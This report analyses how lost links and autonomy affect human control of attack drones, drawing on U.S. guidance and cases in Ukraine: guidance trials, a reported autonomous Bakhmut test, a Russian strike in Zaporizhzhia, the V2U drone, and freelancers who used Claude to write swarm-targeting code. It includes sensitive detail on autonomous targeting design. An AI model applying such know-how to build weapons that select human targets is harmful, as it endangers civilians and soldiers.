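A force could adapt this rule for weapons, but permission to fire should lapse as soon as the link is interrupted, because a mistaken attack is irreversible. Waiting before declaring the link lost makes sense for an airliner-sized drone, which usually does little harm by flying straight on for a few seconds. After a short interruption, a waiting period might be enough to restore permission to fire, but after a long one only a person should be able to restore it, because the target and the people around it may have changed.

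The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends treating an unmanned system as unsafe until somebody can verify that it is in a safe state. It also recommends that whoever controls the system check its state before starting a task, and that one operator keep active control during any handover. The guide accepts consent to fire from either a person or authorised software that applies criteria an operator has set or verified, so a person need not approve each shot. Under that advice, software could restore permission to fire by itself if an operator had approved the recovery rule beforehand.

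When contact resumes, the operator needs to know what mode the weapon is in, which target it is following and what it did while out of contact. The weapon must also verify that new commands come from its own side, not from an enemy imitating the operator. This takes time, and many weapons may reconnect at once when a jammer stops. If ten drones reconnected together and the operator needed 30 seconds for each, checking them all would take five minutes. Unless each drone holds fire until the operator has checked it, some will be able to fire without effective supervision.

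The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, by the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp, looks at what happens when a person intervenes in the decisions of an autonomous weapon. Jensen and Sharp expect states to use such weapons and think the law of war does not require a human to make every decision. But they want states to design them so that commanders can step back in, because the software may fail in unforeseen situations. They give the example of a Soviet officer who declined to report a false warning of a missile attack, although his computers rated it as highly reliable.

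Automation bias is likely to grow as the machines prove more accurate. It would be especially serious after a lost link, because an operator who has just reconnected knows less than usual about the scene, while the weapon's sensors have been tracking it throughout. The operator may therefore be tempted to let the weapon continue, even if its software has misinterpreted the sensor data.

Jensen and Sharp want a way to punish people who intervene wrongly, but they would not blame anyone whose decision was justifiable in the circumstances, whatever the result. The threat of punishment could still make operators more passive, because stopping an attack is a visible choice they may have to answer for, while letting it continue can look like the machine's decision. A force could reduce this pressure by stating in advance that holding fire while the operator catches up is normally justified. It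 would also need to hold operators to account for failing to intervene when they had enough time and information.

Jensen and Sharp also argue that commanders cannot be responsible for an errant weapon if they cannot control it or at least turn it off. This would leave a troubling gap in responsibility when a link is lost, because nobody can turn off a jammed drone until it reconnects. But the commander still chose to launch a weapon that might lose contact, and approved or accepted the rules it would follow when that happened. The "appropriate care" that the U.S. Department of Defense directive requires should include knowing, before launch, what could permit the weapon to fire again.

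## What has happened in Ukraine

Drones that can finish an attack after losing their link to the pilot are now common in Ukraine. With most of them, the pilot picks the target and software only flies the last stretch. In a few reported cases, the software also chose the target. Someone had decided before the attack to operate those drones without a link, so a rule about what a weapon may do "when the link fails" would not have applied.

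### Software that flies the last stretch

The last few hundred metres of an attack are often the hardest to fly by hand, because jamming can cut the video and a moving target shifts quickly in the camera's view. On current Ukrainian first-person-view drones, the operator locks on to a target and machine vision takes over for that stretch, according to Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). An unnamed source in the Russian defence industry described much the same arrangement to the state news agency TASS, saying that a drone with new software keeps pursuing a target the operator has identified even if jamming starts or the video fails.

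In American terms these drones are semi-autonomous, because a person has chosen the target.

The best public test results come from Ukraine. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in September 2026, describes a trial of seven companies' guidance systems. The ministry ran the trial with Brave1, a government-backed group that supports defence technology. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and then hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two successes to pass. Six of the seven passed.

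With only three attempts, a drone that hit half the time would have an even chance of passing, although six of the seven companies would be unlikely to pass if all their drones were that poor. The ministry does not mention jamming, decoys or similar vehicles nearby, so the trial shows that the guidance can work but not how often it would hit the wrong truck.

The distance also matters for oversight. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres, which is long enough for an operator with a good link to notice a bus and call off the attack. A drone that finishes the attack alone from that distance loses that safeguard.

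The ministry also says that successful strikes using AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year. This count of hits could have risen simply because units flew ten times as many guided drones. The ministry gives no combat hit rate with or without guidance, so the figure doesn't show how much the software improves a pilot's chances of hitting a target.

Simulations give some idea of what makes the task difficult. Anthropic had AI models write guidance software for a simulated drone and improve it over 12 launches. Software by the best model, Claude Opus 5, hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80 percent of launches. The rate fell to 47 percent when the car moved at road speed and to 8 percent when the colours were drab. No model wrote software that could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. These rates measure how well AI models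 write such software, and fielded drones may do much better. But they suggest that a result against one easily visible vehicle may not hold for one that somebody is trying to hide.

### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that Ukraine had tested drones set to destroy anything in a given area. The test had taken place about two years before the report, near the cities of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The report quoted Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker whom the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes as a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry.

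According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, the Ukrainian military sent ten quadcopters three to five kilometres, which took about ten minutes. The drones then switched to what Kokhanovskyy calls "Terminator mode" and searched for targets by themselves. Nobody could watch because, as he put it, "There is no connection to the drone at all". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* repeats this quotation. The Ukrainians later sent piloted drones to see what had happened, and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) gives the number of dead as two.

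People therefore chose the area, the distance and the moment when the search began, and the software chose each object to attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the drones cut their own communications link, while Kokhanovskyy describes them as having none. In both accounts, the drones were out of contact by design, not because of jamming.

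The evidence is thin because it rests on one drone maker, who was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. The piloted drones could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but other weapons might have hit them, since the site was near a heavily contested town. They also couldn't show whether the soldiers were already wounded or trying to surrender when the attacking drones found them. The accounts mention only three targets for ten drones, and it is unknown what the others hit, if anything.

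According to Small Wars Journal, the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. That overlooks the UN report on a possible case several years earlier, involving the Kargu-2 in Libya. The test is new because someone from the side that launched the drones says they were meant to kill without an operator.

Kokhanovskyy says the project has gone no further because of government restrictions. An academic cited by Tom's Hardware concluded instead that the test must have shown military reasons to keep people in the loop. The published details do not favor either explanation. Nobody has said how many soldiers ten piloted drones would have hit on the same day, or how many of the ten autonomous drones crashed.

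### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times investigated the attack in August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the findings in detail.

Ukrainian specialists examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas, a cheap Russian type, that had struck the city. They found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Each drone also carried a small civilian Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer's memory was not encrypted, so the specialists could read it. It held images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code listing the kinds of object it should recognise and attack.

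They believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, where its software was to pick the final target, such as a propane tank. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there before reaching a target.

This makes the case less clear than the headlines suggest. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports analysts' concern that machines are now left to determine what counts as a legitimate target. But in Zaporizhzhia a person had already chosen a petrol station in a city as the target, which put civilians in danger whatever the software did next. The immediate failure was apparently in how the drone flew, and nothing in these accounts shows that the software mistook the three people for a target.

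There is good evidence that the drone flew without an operator. Radio silence alone would not prove this, because drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable emit no radio signals either, but the specialists describe a camera and a computer and mention no cable. Nvidia confirmed to The New York Times that photographs of the hardware showed its product. The evidence that the software chose the target in the last few seconds is weaker. The code shows what kinds of object the drone could attack, but the drone could have hit the same building by following its programmed route, before the software had selected anything.

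The evidence also comes almost entirely from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. The reporters saw wreckage from two drones of this kind, but Meduza points out that the one that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July, and says Russia has been testing such drones over the city since May. This makes the general account more credible than evidence from a single drone would. No one has publicly identified the Russian officer who approved the strike or the trials.

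### Russia's V2U

There is more evidence about the design of the V2U, a separate Russian drone, than about any one attack. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" it as a fully autonomous weapon. Ukrainian analysts who examined intercepted V2Us found enough computing power to run recognition software, but not the communication parts an operator would need to control them. In combat, the drones have flown under jamming, selected targets independently and coordinated in groups, apparently using visual markings on one another.

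If that is right, the V2U, like the Zaporizhzhia drone, has no link from the start. Someone must still decide where to launch it and what its software should recognise, but the published findings do not show who makes these decisions or how large an area it may search. The conclusion about target selection also depends partly on watching the drones from outside. A drone that turns towards a truck may have selected it, or may be flying to coordinates that someone loaded earlier.

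CSIS says Russia has kept developing the V2U drone "despite resulting civilian casualties". *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident database, says the drone has attacked groups of people, including at markets. The entry is an AI-generated summary of news, so it should carry little weight by itself.

These reports seem to conflict with what Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told The New York Times, that the Zaporizhzhia strike was the first documented case of an autonomous Russian drone killing civilians. Both can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries, or if nobody could establish that the software had chosen the targets. The second explanation is quite likely, because it is hard to prove that software chose a target.

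### How CSIS can say that nobody has fielded full autonomy

Bondar also co-wrote the July 2026 CSIS paper that says nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning full autonomy aboard the drone itself. The same paper calls the V2U "fully autonomous" and later says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. CSIS appears to use two standards. Under the stricter one, the drone has to do everything itself once a person has given it a goal.

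The reported cases fall short of that in different places. This table shows who performed each task.

| Task | Piloted drone with final guidance | Bakhmut test | Zaporizhzhia strike | V2U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the route | Person | Person, up to the search area | Person | Not reported |
| Navigating on the way | Person | Not reported | Machine | Machine |
| Choosing the object to attack | Person | Machine | Machine, as designed | Machine |
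| Flying the final approach | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Deciding how to strike | Person | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

CSIS would call a weapon autonomous only if "machine" appeared in every row. The Pentagon's definition depends mainly on the third row. By that test, three of the four columns probably describe autonomous weapons, and the July statement is consistent with all of them. The statement is about how much of the mission a drone can handle, so it gives little reassurance that a human chooses the targets.

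Even the third row is open to argument in the Zaporizhzhia case. A lawyer could argue that the tanks at one petrol station are a "specific target group", which would make the drone semi-autonomous under American policy. Another could reply that the operator chose only a place and a general class of object. If the first reading were accepted, a drone with no link to its operator, choosing between tanks in the middle of a city, would be exempt from the Pentagon's senior review.

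In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War wrote that drones with machine learning still needed an operator to identify targets and generally needed some communication with the operator. In July, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, told RBC-Ukraine that fully autonomous drones might still be years away. By August 2026, Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, said that Ukraine's armed forces were testing AI that selects targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza reports no known deaths from those tests.

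### What each side has said about authorisation

The defence ministry gave Ukraine's clearest official position in its account of its guidance trial, where it wrote that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". The account doesn't specify which human, who could be the pilot, the pilot's commander or the officer who approved the mission. It also doesn't specify whether the decision concerns a particular target or only the launch.

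News reports also describe a government ban, but they give at least three versions of it. Small Wars Journal says Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. dev.ua says the ban covers that stage only when the target is enemy personnel, and Tom's Hardware describes it as a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans. None of the three reports quotes the rule.

The first version would forbid the guidance that the ministry has just recommended for purchase, so it is very unlikely to be accurate. The second would allow that guidance against vehicles but not against a soldier, even one a pilot had selected. The third would let software guide a drone onto a soldier as long as a person had selected the target. It is also unclear whether the Bakhmut test broke any of these rules, because they may not have existed at the time.

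A ban on targeting people would be consistent with the other reports. According to dev.ua, New Scientist mentioned accounts from 2023 of Ukrainian drones that found and attacked targets without help, but the targets were vehicles. The Crimean tests could also comply if they are limited to equipment. But Tom's Hardware reports that officials at the June press event indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. If the ban is the main obstacle to the "Terminator" project, as Kokhanovskyy says, a fairly small change to the ban's wording could restart the project.

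Russia has said less publicly about who may order the use of autonomous weapons. The TASS source says an operator identifies the target for one product, but not who may order its use. In April 2025 President Vladimir Putin called for integrating domestically made, "protected" AI into automated command systems, according to CSIS's study of Russian drones, but that concerns where the technology comes from. A draft Russian strategy would also create a certification system for uncrewed aircraft and autonomous systems that use AI, so some authority may eventually have to approve them. Certification would not determine which officer could send one to attack a city.

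People outside the military chain of command may make some of these choices. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in Russia, probably freelancers, who used the company's Claude models from May 2026 to write software for a swarm of attack drones. They designed it to select targets and order detonation without human involvement, and "person" was one of the target classes. They trained the recognition software on Ukrainian combat footage sorted into "enemy" and "friendly", and Anthropic mentions no category for civilians or surrendered soldiers.

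The group tested its code in simulations and on circuit boards. Anthropic banned the accounts and does not report that anyone fielded the code. The group claimed funding from the Russian defence ministry and other sources, which Anthropic could not verify. Still, if an army bought such software, its officers would inherit a few programmers' decision to target people. They would need to examine the list of target classes to discover this, because testing whether the drone hits what it aims at would not reveal the missing categories.

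### Which limits have support and which remain untested

The practice with the most support is letting a drone finish an attack on a target that a person has picked. Both sides use this kind of guidance, and Ukraine has tested several versions against a common standard. But nobody has published the most important number for oversight, which is how often a drone switches to the wrong object after its pilot gives up control. An operator who still had a link to the drone could have caught that error. Without this number, a commander has little basis for deciding whether to limit autonomous guidance to the last two seconds before impact or the last 20.

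The evidence for letting software choose new targets inside an area is much weaker. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the Bakhmut test suggests that ten drones could find something to attack. It does not show that they stayed inside the area or would have ignored an ambulance.

The Zaporizhzhia drone apparently had two of the limits that many proposals rely on, a fixed destination and a list of permitted objects, but neither protected the people nearby. Limiting where a weapon goes helps only if the place is a lawful target and the weapon can fly there reliably. An ordinary legal review of the target would have ruled out this strike, and so would the Red Cross's limits.

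Several other proposals have had no public test in this war. The drones in the three cases had no link, so these cases offer no evidence about an operator's veto or about how permission to fire should return after jamming. The reports don't mention an expiry time or a minimum level of confidence for an attack. Either side's software may well include such limits, but neither government has said how any performed.

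Better evidence will be hard to get. As Small Wars Journal points out, a weapon with little or no data link may leave no operator log or video. Investigators learned as much as they did in Zaporizhzhia because some drones failed to explode and their computer memory was readable. If Russia starts encrypting that memory, investigators will learn much less from future wrecks.
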